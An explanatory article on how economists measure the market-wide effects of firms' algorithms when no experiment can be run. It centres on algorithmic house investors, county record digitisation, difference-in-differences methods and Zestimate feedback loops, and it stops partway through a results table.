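# Measuring how algorithms change whole markets when firms use their own systems and no experiment can be run

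## What a market-level effect is and why it is hard to measure

Companies now use algorithms for decisions that people used to make by judgement, such as what to pay for a house, what rent to ask, when to change the price of petrol, and whom to interview for a job. An algorithm here is a procedure that a computer can carry out, usually a statistical model fitted to past data. Most researchers who study these tools look at whether the tools improve the decision itself, for example by comparing judges' bail rulings with a model's predictions. That approach works when one person decides alone, but in a market it misses how one firm's better decision can change the prices that everybody else faces.

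*The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) illustrates the point with hiring. Suppose an employer's algorithm picks out philosophy graduates of one university as strong data analysts whom other employers have overlooked. If rival firms start hiring these graduates too, their wages go up, even at firms that have no algorithm.

Raymond studies the market for houses in four states of the American South. Some of the buyers there are algorithmic investors, companies that use predictive models to choose houses to let or resell. One of them, Amherst Residential, has described software that evaluates about 500 new listings a day, estimates the rent and costs of each, and gives the buying team a ranked list every morning. Human investors buy for the same purposes but rely on judgement, often that of a specialist who goes to open houses and talks to local business owners. Households buying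 a home to live in made 89 percent of the purchases in Raymond's data, while algorithmic investors made about 2 percent after they entered the market.

When algorithmic investors enter a town, nearly all its buyers still don't use a model, but the prices they pay may change. Adopters are firms or buyers that use an algorithm for the decision in question, and non-adopters are those that don't. The market-level effect of algorithm use is the change it causes in a market's prices and allocations (who ends up with which house), counted over all participants, not only adopters. It includes second-order effects, which are changes in what non-adopters pay, buy or earn because others adopted.

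### Two towns

An invented example shows how much a measured effect can depend on the comparison used. Alder and Birch are similar towns, and all their houses are alike. In Alder, 100 houses sell in a year. Algorithmic investors buy 10 of them for $210,000 each, and other buyers buy the remaining 90 for $208,000 each. No algorithmic investor has entered Birch, where houses sell for $200,000.

A researcher with data only from Alder can compare its buyers with one another. The investors paid 210 and the others 208, so the algorithms seem to have raised prices by 2, and only for the people who used them. With data from both towns, the researcher can compare the towns' average prices. Alder's average is (10 × 210 + 90 × 208) / 100 = 208.2, which is 8.2 above Birch's.

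Comparing investors with other buyers in Alder gives the wrong answer because the investors' arrival also raised the price the other buyers paid, to 208. Either those buyers had to outbid the investors, or sellers saw what the investors had paid down the road and asked for more. Either way, the non-adopters paid 8 more than buyers in Birch, and subtracting their price from the investors' price removes that 8. This leaves only the effect on adopters minus the effect on non-adopters, 10 − 8 = 2. The market-level effect is the average of the two effects, weighted by the number of buyers in each group: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Alder's sellers took in 820 more than they would have at Birch's prices, and 720 of that came from buyers who used no algorithm.

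Comparing firms inside a market can also overstate an effect. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) uses simulated markets in which the true effects are known. In the smallest, four firms choose how much to produce, the price falls as total output rises, and each firm learns by trial and error which quantity is most profitable. Half the firms then get a subsidy on every unit. Each market was also run from the same starting point and with the same random draws, once with no subsidy and once with a subsidy for all. Compared with no subsidy, subsidised firms' profit rose by 101.5, while their unsubsidised rivals' profit fell by 50.0 because the extra output pushed the price down. The difference between the two groups is therefore 151.5, but the average firm gained about 26, and a subsidy for everyone would have raised profit by 45.6. The comparison gave far too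 large an effect because the two groups' profits moved in opposite directions, whereas in Alder it gave too small an effect because the non-adopters' price moved the same way as the adopters'.

More sophisticated statistics did not help. Demiroglu tried five estimators, two of them built on machine learning, and when firms received the subsidy at random, all five came within 1 percent of the wrong figure. These markets are small and artificial, and the treatment is a subsidy, not an algorithm. The sizes therefore don't carry over to housing, but the subtraction is the same.

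The 8.2 is also only the effect on Alder's prices of the adoption that took place, one purchase in ten. It does not show what would happen if every buyer had a model. The theory of experiments usually targets that larger quantity, which *Interference and Complex Experiments* (Imbens, 2024) defines as the average outcome with everyone exposed minus the average outcome with no one exposed. Estimating it from partial adoption requires markets with different amounts of adoption. In Demiroglu's simulation, no estimator could recover the all-against-none effect when the same share of firms had the subsidy in every market. When the share varied between a quarter, a half and three quarters, and firms were chosen at random, the estimators that took rivals' treatment into account came within 10 percent of it.

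### The assumption that prices break

Standard methods for measuring cause and effect rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The part that matters here is the no-spillover assumption, which is that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. A unit is whatever the researcher compares, such as a patient, a firm or a county, and the treatment is the thing whose effect the researcher wants to know. Donald Rubin, the statistician who coined the term, wrote in 1986 that a unit's outcome must stay the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive" (quoted in NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology*). The assumption is reasonable for headache tablets, since one patient's tablet does not affect another patient's headache.

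Buyers in a market face the same price, so treating some of them can affect the others by changing that price. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, analyse what this means for a randomised trial. Suppose an experimenter gave valuation software to a random half of the buyers in a large market. Comparing the halves would show the direct effect, which is the software's effect on a buyer at a fixed market price. It would miss the indirect effect, which reaches everyone through the change in price. So even a trial that randomises individuals perfectly would not measure the market-level effect.

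Munro and colleagues offer a way to calculate the indirect effect. The experimenter adds small random changes to the price each person faces, for instance through the fees of an online marketplace, and learns from people's responses how strongly outcomes depend on price. This requires someone who can set a separate fee for each user and a market so large that no single participant can affect prices, and house sales in a town meet neither condition.

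Researchers disagree about how important the no-spillover assumption is. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman argues that it is mostly unnecessary because researchers can now model spillovers without much difficulty. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), the statistics blog post that reports her view, agrees but adds that untangling spillovers is an ill-posed problem, meaning roughly that the data alone do not settle the answer, and that solving it takes reasonable prior assumptions. Imbens sounds more cautious, saying that researchers can learn little if every unit's treatment can affect every other unit in any way. In practice, these views lead to much the same advice, which is to specify beforehand how far spillovers travel and what form they take.

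The simplest assumption is that buyers affect only others in the same market. Buyers in Alder may affect one another to any degree, but not buyers in Birch. The researcher then treats each town as a single unit. Imbens counts this as the well-understood case, as long as the researcher knows where the boundaries lie and everyone inside them gets the same treatment.

### The experiment nobody can run

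The ideal experiment would treat whole places as units. As Raymond describes it, a researcher would randomly assign counties to two groups, one where investors could use machine learning to value houses and one where every valuation would rest on human judgement. Comparing prices, allocations and the mix of buyers across the groups would give the causal effect of algorithmic investors on the market. Because the assignment was random, a booming local economy could not explain the difference.

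Outside the experiment, investors choose where to go. They may well choose places where prices are already rising, so high prices in the towns they enter could be the reason they entered rather than the result. Raymond names three further obstacles to solving this problem.

Because entry can change how households and human investors behave, researchers have to compare whole markets. They cannot control which software house buyers in each county use, so they have to find a natural experiment. This is an event that no one in the study controls and that changes conditions in some markets but not others, almost as if at random.

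The event must also affect the whole market rather than particular firms. Comparing companies that use algorithms with companies that do not can mislead, because they also differ in many other ways. An algorithmic investor may have cheaper capital, a larger portfolio or different plans for the houses. If it pays more than a local landlord for the same bungalow, its model may not be the reason.

When a single central algorithm guides decisions, a researcher can observe the day it starts. House investors each build their own model and keep it private, so there is no single start date. A researcher can instead look for a change in something every firm's system needs, such as machine-readable data or a fast connection, because that affects the ability to use any algorithm at all. Raymond used the dates on which counties moved their property records from paper to electronic databases. Because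 the models are private, the researcher also needs some way to tell which firms rely on them.

### The statistical tools

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in affected units with the change in unaffected ones. In the invented towns, suppose houses sold for an average of 201 in Alder and 198 in Birch a year before the investors came. Alder's average then rose by 7.2 and Birch's by 2, so the estimated effect is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. The plain comparison of the two towns gave 8.2 because it included the existing gap of 3.

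The estimated effect also depends on how the average is weighted. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) compare death rates among working-age adults in US counties before and after some states widened public health insurance in 2014. If every county is weighted equally, deaths per 100,000 rose by 9.3 where states widened insurance and by 9.1 elsewhere, an effect of 0.1 (the figures are rounded). If counties are weighted by population, the rises are 3.7 and 6.3, and the effect is −2.6. Both estimates are correct, the first for the average county and the second for the average adult. A study of house prices must also choose between the average town and the average sale.

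**Parallel trends** is the assumption that affected and unaffected units would have moved alike without the change. In the example, it means that Alder's prices would also have risen by 2 without the investors. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe Alder without the investors. Researchers can only check related facts, such as whether the towns had similar incomes and populations beforehand. Baker and colleagues stress that randomisation makes groups comparable by design, whereas parallel trends is a claim about what would have happened, and a doubtful one when the people who choose the treatment know something about the future. For example, the assumption fails if an investor picks Alder because a factory is about to open there.

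The estimate also depends on the investors in Alder not affecting prices in Birch. Suppose buyers whom the investors outbid in Alder went to Birch and pushed prices there up by 1. Birch's rise would then overstate the ordinary trend, and the estimate of 5.2 would be 1 too low. Butts, in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021), therefore uses comparison units that are too far away for the spillover to reach.

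An **event study** makes the difference-in-differences comparison separately for each period before and after the change, usually with the last period before it as the baseline, and plots the estimates. As Miller explains in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (2023), the estimates for the years before the event are a kind of placebo test. They should lie near zero because nothing had happened yet. If Alder was already pulling away from Birch three years before the investors arrived, the plot would show it. Estimates near zero before the event are reassuring, but they cannot rule out another shock in the same year as the event.

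Many changes reach different places at different dates, which economists call a staggered rollout. This gives each town several possible comparisons, but the usual regression also compares towns that have just changed with towns that changed earlier. If the effect in those earlier towns is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth as if it were an ordinary trend, and can in principle give a negative estimate when every true effect is positive. Economists took years to notice this problem. Newer estimators avoid it by comparing only with towns that have not changed yet.

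Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, measured how much this matters by rerunning 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The old and new estimates had opposite signs in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, depending on the method. In only 3 to 4 percent, the signs were opposite and the difference was larger than chance would explain. The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors 9 or 40 percent larger on average, depending on the method. An older study is therefore probably not wrong just because it used the usual regression. Neither the usual regression nor the newer methods correct for a failure of parallel trends or a spillover into the comparison towns.

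A **triple difference** compares the difference-in-differences for two groups inside the same market. If an investor's model could read the records of some of Alder's houses and not others, a researcher could ask whether the readable ones changed more. This removes the effect of anything that affects the whole town alike, such as the new factory, so it is good evidence about the cause. But it can be a poor measure of the total effect, as the 2 in Alder was, because it also removes any effect of the algorithms that reaches both groups.

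An **instrument** is a variable that shifts adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption. In a supporting test, Raymond uses the completeness of a county's property records before they went online, since patchy records are of little use to a model. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that the share of algorithmic purchases is 10 percentage points higher in towns with complete records than in towns with patchy ones, and prices are $6,000 higher. If the records influence prices only by attracting algorithmic buyers, each percentage point of algorithmic buying adds $600. But if complete records are a sign of a well-run county that also has good schools, the schools would account for some of the $6,000. Raymond argues that the quality of the records reflects old local record-keeping habits and not the strength of the housing market, which is plausible but cannot be proved from the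 data.

Economists have combined these tools with theory about how an algorithmic buyer could change what others pay. Some studies follow a staggered change in a shared input, as with the property records, and others use shocks to the infrastructure of financial markets or moments when people gained or lost access to generative AI. Where firms do not disclose adoption, as with petrol stations and online shops, researchers infer it from price movements. For apartment rents, they have records of who adopted, and they also use a conduct test to check whether the observed prices fit firms that compete or firms that maximise their joint profit.

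## Theory: how algorithmic buyers can change what other buyers pay

An algorithmic investor can affect other buyers only if its model values some houses differently from the people already bidding. Raymond describes that difference with a short model. In it, x stands for the features of a house that appear in county records, such as floor area, age and number of bedrooms. The features apparent only on a visit, such as the finish of the kitchen, traffic noise or the smell of a nearby farm, are written z. The function f(x,z) is the best estimate of the house's value that anyone could make from both.

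A person who visits the house has both x and z but may weigh them badly. Raymond writes the human estimate as h = f + D, where D is a systematic error, meaning one that recurs in houses of the same kind and does not average out. For example, buyers may pay too much for a swimming pool in hot weather. The algorithm has only x, so its estimate is m = E[f | x], the average value of all houses with the same records. Subtracting the human estimate from the algorithm's gives

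m − h = (E[f | x] − f) − D.

The bracketed term is the information gap, the error the algorithm makes because it has no data on z. D is the human error.

For example, a house might be worth f = 200, in thousands of dollars. People tend to undervalue houses like it by 10, so D = −10 and h = 190. Houses with the same records are worth 197 on average, so m = 197. This one is worth 3 more because of a new kitchen that the records omit, so m − h = −3 + 10 = 7. The algorithm comes closer to the true value despite having less information, because the human error of 10 is bigger than the 3 that the kitchen adds.

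Now suppose the house next door has identical records but backs onto a noisy road and is worth only 180. The algorithm still estimates 197, while a person with the same error of −10 estimates 170. The gap between the two estimates is 27, of which 17 is the algorithm's error. An investor who bids the algorithm's estimate will tend to win houses like this one, whose flaws don't appear in the data. Economists call this adverse selection, and a careful investor allows for it by bidding below the estimate.

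The equation assumes that the algorithm has learned true values. But many valuation models learn from past sale prices, which are set by people who make the error D. If every house with these records had sold for 10 too little, a model trained on sale prices would estimate 187 instead of 197, and the investor would lose to the person at 190. The algorithm keeps its advantage if the error depends on something outside its data. Raymond's main example is the seller's race. If buyers pay less for similar houses when the seller is Black or Hispanic, a model that ignores race averages that discount over all houses with the same records, so each estimate falls only slightly. The advantage can also survive if the investor predicts something other than sale prices, as Amherst does when it estimates rents.

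Raymond argues that people's systematic errors and their extra information must both matter in practice, because algorithmic investors entered the counties studied and human investors stayed. If people made no systematic errors, their extra information would always give them the advantage, and algorithmic investors would stay away. If people had no extra information, algorithmic investors would drive them out.

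### Competition for the same house

Competing offers on a house work roughly like an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose two people want a house worth 200 and will pay up to 190 and 185. The second drops out at 185, so the first pays about 185. An investor whose model values the house at 197, and who needs 9 for repairs and profit, will bid up to 188. If the investor joins the bidding, the first person still buys the house but pays about 188. The county's records show an ordinary sale between two households, with no sign that the investor's bid raised the price by about 3.

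If the investor's limit had been 195, the investor would have won at 190, 5 more than the price without the investor. One extra bidder can't add more than that 5, the gap between the top two human limits. The price would rise further only if a second algorithmic investor also had a limit above 190. In a market with dozens of similar buyers, the top two limits are almost equal, so one more bidder barely changes the price. The effect can be much larger in a thin market, where only a few people want any particular house.

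As long as the other bidders don't change the most they are willing to pay, this kind of competition can raise prices but not lower them. When people overvalue a house, the investor drops out early without affecting the price. Competition should therefore raise the prices of houses that people had been undervaluing and change other prices little. Raymond contrasts this with an ordinary rise in demand, which would raise all house prices alike.

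### Reference prices and the Zestimate

An algorithm can also raise what buyers pay for houses it never valued, because estate agents, appraisers and buyers judge a house by what similar houses nearby sold for recently. If an investor's bid raises one sale from 185 to 190, the next seller on the street can point to the higher price. Raymond notes that this could happen through anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first number one sees, or through the rules that appraisers follow. The effect can also lower prices, since an investor who buys cheaply from sellers in a hurry leaves a low price for the next buyer to cite.

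House investors keep their valuations private, but Zillow, the leading American property website, publishes an algorithmic estimate, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Researchers can record these estimates and the dates on which the formula changed. Studies of the Zestimate show how strongly people respond to a valuation they can see. An investor's private valuation can affect other buyers only through bids and sale prices, so the size of the response may be quite different.

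Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 properties in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years from March 2019. Better houses have both higher Zestimates and higher prices, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that Zestimates affect prices. Instead, they used three updates to Zillow's formula in 2019 as an instrument, because each update changed the Zestimate produced by the same recorded features. This design assumes that buyers and sellers did not change how they valued those features in the same way at the same time.

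A 1 percent higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. For a $400,000 house, an extra $4,000 on the Zestimate added about $2,900 to the asking price. The effect was 0.579 percent in a sample limited to listings from about a month either side of each update, where the assumption behind the estimate is safest.

Buyers responded much less than sellers. For a given asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent, or about $320 on the same house. The estimate uses only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. Its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 0.16 percent, and without the June update the estimate falls to 0.054 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence about buyers is therefore weak, unlike the strong evidence that sellers follow the Zestimate.

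Using Zillow's updates in a similar way, Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimate that a $10,000 increase in the Zestimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500. This is nearly twice the response Fu and colleagues found, perhaps because Fu and colleagues held the asking price fixed. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold in Greater Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019. Sale prices also responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate, and people relied on it more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. Fu and colleagues warn that earlier research on the Zestimate mostly used the graph of past values on Zillow's pages. Zillow recalculates that graph with its current formula, so it may not show the values buyers saw at the time.

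A published estimate can raise prices even when it is accurate. According to *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), sellers who are less uncertain about their home's value set a higher minimum price and wait for a buyer who values the home highly. The publisher's release, INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), reports average gains of 5.94 percent in buyers' surplus (what the home is worth to them minus what they pay) and 4.36 percent in sellers' profit. However, the study's model leaves out bidding wars and has buyers look at one house at a time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, so these gains do not account for competition between buyers.

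### Human buyers move to other houses

The information gap also affects where human investors do best. A third house has the same records as the other two, but a careful renovation makes it worth 230. The algorithm still estimates 197, while a person with the usual error of −10 estimates 220. So m − h = −33 + 10 = −23, and no algorithmic investor will come close to the winning bid.

If algorithmic investors raise the prices of well-documented houses, human investors have reason to look for less well-documented ones. Suppose two people with limits of 220 and 212 are bidding for such a house, so the price is about 212. A human investor who used to buy ordinary bungalows joins in with a limit of 217, and the price rises to 217. The buyer pays 5 more because of algorithms elsewhere, even though no algorithm valued this house highly. The houses the investor stopped bidding on have lost a human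 bidder and gained an algorithmic one, so their prices could move either way.

To test for this, a researcher must know which houses the data describe badly. Raymond trains a model on sales from before the county's records went online and checks its predictions against other sales from the same period. A house that sold for far more than predicted probably has good features that the records omit, so a visit is most useful there. Counting the recorded features wouldn't be enough, because some predict price better than others, as the number of bedrooms does compared with the number of sheds.

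### Models that learn from prices they influenced

Valuation models later learn from the sale prices that algorithms have raised or lowered, which creates a feedback loop. On Zillow, a higher Zestimate raises a home's asking price, and Zillow then uses the asking and sale prices to calculate the Zestimates of similar homes. Malik and Manzoor find that a $10,000 higher sale price raises the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more.

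Whether an error dies out depends on how much of it each round of sales passes on. If each round passes on 70 percent, less than 3 percent of the error is left after ten rounds. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar houses using the responses they had estimated, raised all the Zestimates by 20 percent on average, and found that prices were back to normal after about 60 weeks.

They also looked for this fading in real prices. When the pandemic began, houses already on the market sold for more than expected relative to their asking prices in some zip codes and for less than expected in others. The difference in asking prices between the two groups reached about 5 percent in July and August 2020, then fell to 2 to 3 percent by the end of the year, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the simulation, but the late estimates are so imprecise that a gap of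 several percent could have remained.

The effect of a one-off error fades, but an investor who keeps paying more than people used to pay pushes prices up again in every round. If a share r of each push is passed on to the next round, the total effect builds up to 1/(1 − r) times that of a single push. That is about 1.2 times for r = 0.15 and 3.3 times for r = 0.7.

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* that when sellers have more bargaining power, estimation errors in either direction raise prices instead of cancelling out. They assume that every house sells for the higher of a website's estimate and the value its owner and some bidders recognise. Suppose a house is worth 200 and the website's estimate is 190. It sells for 200, the website's formula attributes the extra 10 to the location, and estimates rise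 for the whole neighbourhood. If the estimate is 210, the seller holds out for 210 and the neighbours raise their own expectations. In a simulated city of about a million houses, prices rose faster when errors were larger.

This result depends on houses never selling below the estimate. In Fu and colleagues' Pittsburgh data, the average sale price was $235,000 and the average Zestimate soon after listing was $249,000. The two averages cover slightly different sets of houses, but they suggest that sales below the estimate were common. A ratchet like this might operate for a while in a very hot market, but probably not in an ordinary one.

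Malik and Manzoor model a different feedback loop, between how accurate an algorithm looks and how much people trust it. People average their own valuation with the published one, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. On million-dollar homes, suppose people's own estimates are typically out by $10,000 and the algorithm's by $20,000. Because the weights depend on squared errors, the algorithm's price gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Sale prices then move closer to the published price, so when the website compares the two, its squared error appears to be only 0.8² = 0.64 times as large as before. The weight rises to 0.28, which makes the algorithm look more accurate still. The weight stops rising at 0.5, where the measured error is $10,000 and the true error is still almost $19,000.

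If the algorithm's initial error is about $14,000, the process continues until people rely on the algorithm entirely. Its measured error is then zero, because sale prices repeat its output. So in this model a more accurate algorithm can make the market worse. Some houses end up overpriced and others underpriced, so average prices need not rise. The result assumes that people take the stated accuracy at face value and that the website doesn't correct it. Malik and Manzoor measured 15 percent reliance on Zillow, far from the total reliance in the model.

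Retraining can also change the effect of adoption over time. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) simulates investors who trade a financial asset using public records and one private clue each, such as news of strong orders at a supplier. Some of them adopt a stronger forecasting algorithm. At the first auction, only the adopters' orders are different. Those orders change the price, and every algorithm takes past prices as input, so even investors with unchanged algorithms then trade differently. Later, investors retrain their algorithms on the new prices.

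Shimao measures how clearly the price reflects investors' private clues rather than unrelated trading. The measure falls from 2.47 before some investors adopt a stronger algorithm to 2.26 right after, and to 2.07 after retraining. It falls because the stronger algorithm can work out from public data much of what a clue would add, so investors trade less on their clues. Much of the further drop after retraining is a second-order effect, because it comes from investors who never bought the stronger algorithm but retrained their old one.

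Non-adopters can also benefit, because the price reflects analysis they could not do. In Shimao's market of trained neural networks, wider adoption made the price 12.4 percent more useful to an observer forecasting with a weak model and 6.8 percent less useful to one with a strong model. A household might similarly learn from investors' purchases that a kind of house had been too cheap. The analogy is loose because houses, unlike shares of the same stock, differ from one another.

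Because algorithmic investors can retrain their models, an estimate of their effect on house prices from the first months after they arrive can differ from one made five years later, even if the number of investors stays the same. Researchers know when Zillow changed its formula but not when a private investor retrained a model, so they can rarely separate the effect of retraining from the effects of other things that grow over time.

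### Telling the channels apart

The three channels can all raise the price that a household pays, but they predict different patterns across houses and buyers.

| Channel | Houses affected | Effect on price | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that models can value and people undervalue | Up or none | Little change for houses without digital records |
| Reference prices | Those similar to a house that an algorithm has priced | Same direction as the earlier sale or estimate | Houses without digital records change too, after a delay |
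| Reallocation | Those that the records describe badly | Up there, unclear where human investors leave | Human investors buy more of the badly described houses |

The counties Raymond studied scanned their paper records in batches, so some houses were temporarily in the electronic database while similar ones nearby were not. Algorithmic investors rarely bought the unscanned houses. If these investors raise prices by competing for houses, prices should rise mainly for scanned houses. If they also change the reference prices that other buyers use, prices should rise for unscanned houses nearby as well. The test assumes that investors who bought few unscanned houses also made few bids on them.

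A price rise among unscanned houses would still leave some doubt about the cause, because human investors moving into that part of the market would also raise prices. A researcher would then need to check who bought the houses. Reallocation should increase human investors' share of purchases, whereas reference prices could raise what households pay without changing who buys. The losing offers on each house would be the most direct evidence on competition, but county records contain only the winning offer.

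## A staggered change in a shared input: property records in four US states

In the United States, much of the data that house investors' models need comes from county governments. The county recorder keeps the deeds, which show who bought each house, when, and in most states for how much. The county assessor records details such as each house's floor area, age and number of bedrooms, so that the county can tax it. For most of their history, counties kept these records in paper books or on microfilm, and a company that wanted them had to send somebody to the county office. When a county moved its records to an online database, models became cheaper to build for every company at once.

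Raymond treats this change as a natural experiment. The 400 counties of Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee put their property records online in different years, so she can compare counties that had just done so with counties whose records were still on paper.

Raymond reports that the people she interviewed for the July 2024 draft rated speed as the biggest gain. Each new sale appeared online at once, so a model could learn from very recent prices. The database also gave firms past sales to train their models on and the features of any house they were considering. Firms had few substitutes for it in the early 2010s. Estate agents' listings contained typing errors, and the companies that sell property data either didn't cover these counties or updated their files too slowly.

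The data cover 6.7 million sales between 2009 and 2021, at an average price of about $207,000. Raymond keeps only arm's-length sales, which are between unrelated parties at a market price, and leaves out foreclosures and sales of several properties together. Households bought 5.99 million houses, human investors 615,000 and algorithmic investors 122,000. By 2023 all the counties had digitised their records back to the early 2000s, so she can study sales from years when investors could not easily look up the records. The four states have some of the best property records in the country. In Texas, where sale prices are not public, putting the records online would have helped a model much less.

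### Which counties went online early

The year of digitisation is the first year in which anyone could read the recorder's files electronically. Raymond got most of the dates from interviews with county officials and checked them against old copies of county websites in the Internet Archive. The assessor's descriptions usually went online at the same time.

A federal push for open government, including a directive in 2009, encouraged counties to digitise. Each state also had to make electronic records legal and choose a common technical standard, so many counties in a state went online within a short period. The order in which a state's counties did so depended on budgets, software problems and the time it took to scan thousands of documents.

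The comparison is valid only if this order was unrelated to the housing market. Raymond tested whether a county's population, education, income, vacancy rate and other features predicted early digitisation among counties in the same state. The links were weak and mostly indistinguishable from chance. Population was one of the strongest predictors, and a county one standard deviation larger than average was 4.5 percentage points more likely to go online early.

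A simpler comparison in the 2024 draft, which ignores state, shows a wider gap, with an average of 84,000 people in early counties and 49,000 in late ones. Unemployment and poverty were almost the same in both groups. The difference in size matters because algorithmic investors preferred big counties. In the same draft, their average purchase was in a county of 498,000 people, compared with 347,000 for human investors. A large county might therefore have put its records online early and also attracted these investors for reasons unrelated to those records.

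### Thirty-five algorithmic investors

Nobody keeps a register of firms that value houses by algorithm, so Raymond built one. She starts with corporate buyers, since housing investors usually buy through a company for legal and tax reasons. She merges subsidiaries with similar names and nearby mailing addresses, and drops buyers that are not housing investors, such as builders, churches, hotels, and banks that have repossessed a house.

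She then sorts the remaining firms by hand, using business registrations, public filings, press coverage, company websites and LinkedIn profiles. A firm counts as algorithmic if it discloses using something like an automated acquisition engine, or if it employs data scientists who work on buying houses. All other investors count as human. This gives 35 algorithmic investors, and the largest include Amherst Residential, Invitation Homes and Progress Residential. No firm changes category during the period.

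The staff records help because a company in the early 2010s could not easily do this work without specialists. Errors are still possible in both directions, since a firm might use a model without telling anyone or advertise one that its buyers ignore. In the 2024 draft, Raymond searched only for firms with at least 80 purchases and assumed that nearly all smaller ones relied on judgement, so a small landlord with a home-made model would have counted as human.

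To check the sorting, she looked at where firms buy. Someone who relies on visits and local knowledge should buy close to home, while a firm with a model can buy anywhere that has data. On average, algorithmic investors made 3 percent of their purchases in the zip code of their headquarters and 21 percent in their own state, compared with 35 and 80 percent for human investors. Algorithmic investors bought in 86 zip codes on average, and human investors in 1.5. These averages weight every firm equally, so a landlord with one house counts as much as Invitation Homes.

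The wide gap shows that the two groups work differently, but it is weaker evidence that the model causes the difference. Algorithmic investors bought an average of 454 houses a year and human investors 1.4, and any firm that buys hundreds of houses will probably look beyond its own zip code.

The group of buyers classed as human investors also changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 draft counted 976,000 purchases by human investors, and the 2025 version counted 615,000. The algorithmic count changed much less, from 111,000 to 122,000, and both versions find that algorithmic investors ended up with about 2 percent of all sales.

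### The event-study equation

For county c in year t, Raymond estimates

y(c,t) = α(c) + δ(t) + Σ β(j) · 1[t − E(c) = j] + γ · X(c,t) + ε(c,t),

where the sum runs over every value of j except −1. The symbols mean the following.

- **y(c,t)** is the share of the houses sold in that county and year that algorithmic investors bought. If 1,000 houses sold and they bought 20, it is 0.02.
- **α(c)** is the county fixed effect, a constant for each county. It absorbs whatever stays the same there, such as the distance to Atlanta.
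- **δ(t)** is the year fixed effect, a constant for each year. It absorbs whatever affected all counties alike, such as a rise in interest rates.
- **E(c)** is the year the county went online, so t − E(c) is the number of years since then. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
- **β(j)** is the effect j years after the county went online. The year before is the baseline, which is why the sum leaves out −1.
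- **X(c,t)** contains the county's population and, in fuller versions, its racial mix, education, income and rents. **γ** measures how strongly each of these is related to the share.
- **ε(c,t)** is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

Counties with more sales get more weight, so the estimates describe the county where an average sale happens rather than the average county. Each year's comparison group is the counties still using paper records. All 400 counties eventually went online, so those that did so after 2017 serve as the last comparison group.

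The design assumes parallel trends, no spillovers, and no change in investors' buying in anticipation of the records going online. Raymond checks the no-spillover assumption by testing whether a model trained on one county's records can value houses in another.

A shorter version of the equation replaces all the β(j) with a single β, multiplied by an indicator that is 1 once a county is online and 0 before. This is the usual regression for staggered changes. Economists call it two-way fixed effects because it includes county and year constants.

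### Why two-way fixed effects fails here

Cedar and Dogwood are invented counties of equal size. Cedar puts its property records online in year 2 and Dogwood in year 3. In both, algorithmic investors buy no houses before the records go online, 1 percent of houses in the first year online, and 2 percent in the second. Nothing else affects their purchases, so these shares are the true effects.

| Share bought by algorithmic investors | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
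|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (online in year 2) | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Dogwood (online in year 3) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

From year 1 to year 2, Cedar's share rises by 1 point while Dogwood's, with its records still on paper, stays at 0. The difference is 1 point, which is Cedar's true effect in that year.

From year 2 to year 3, Dogwood goes online and its share rises by 1. Cedar was already online, so the regression treats it as an unaffected comparison. But Cedar's share also rises by 1, because the effect there is still growing. The regression subtracts this rise from Dogwood's and estimates an effect of 1 − 1 = 0.

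In this example the two-way fixed effects estimate is the average of the two comparisons, or 0.5 points. The effect was at least 1 point in both counties whenever they were online, and its average over the three cases in which a county was online is (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.33 points. If Cedar's share had jumped to 4 percent in year 3, the later comparison would have been 1 − 3 = −2 and the regression estimate would have been −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

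If Cedar had stayed at 1 percent in year 3, the later comparison would have given 1 − 0 = 1, and the regression's estimate would have been correct.

The newer estimators avoid the error by discarding the comparison with Cedar in year 3. They would give an effect of 1 for year 2 and no estimate for year 3, because no county was still on paper by then. This is why the counties that waited until after 2017 are so useful to Raymond. Without them, she would have no comparison group for the middle of the 2010s.

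### How much algorithmic buying rose

Raymond ran the ordinary regression and four newer estimators, each named after the economists who devised it. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in the share of houses that algorithmic investors bought.

| Method | Rise in share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Sun and Abraham | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
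| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

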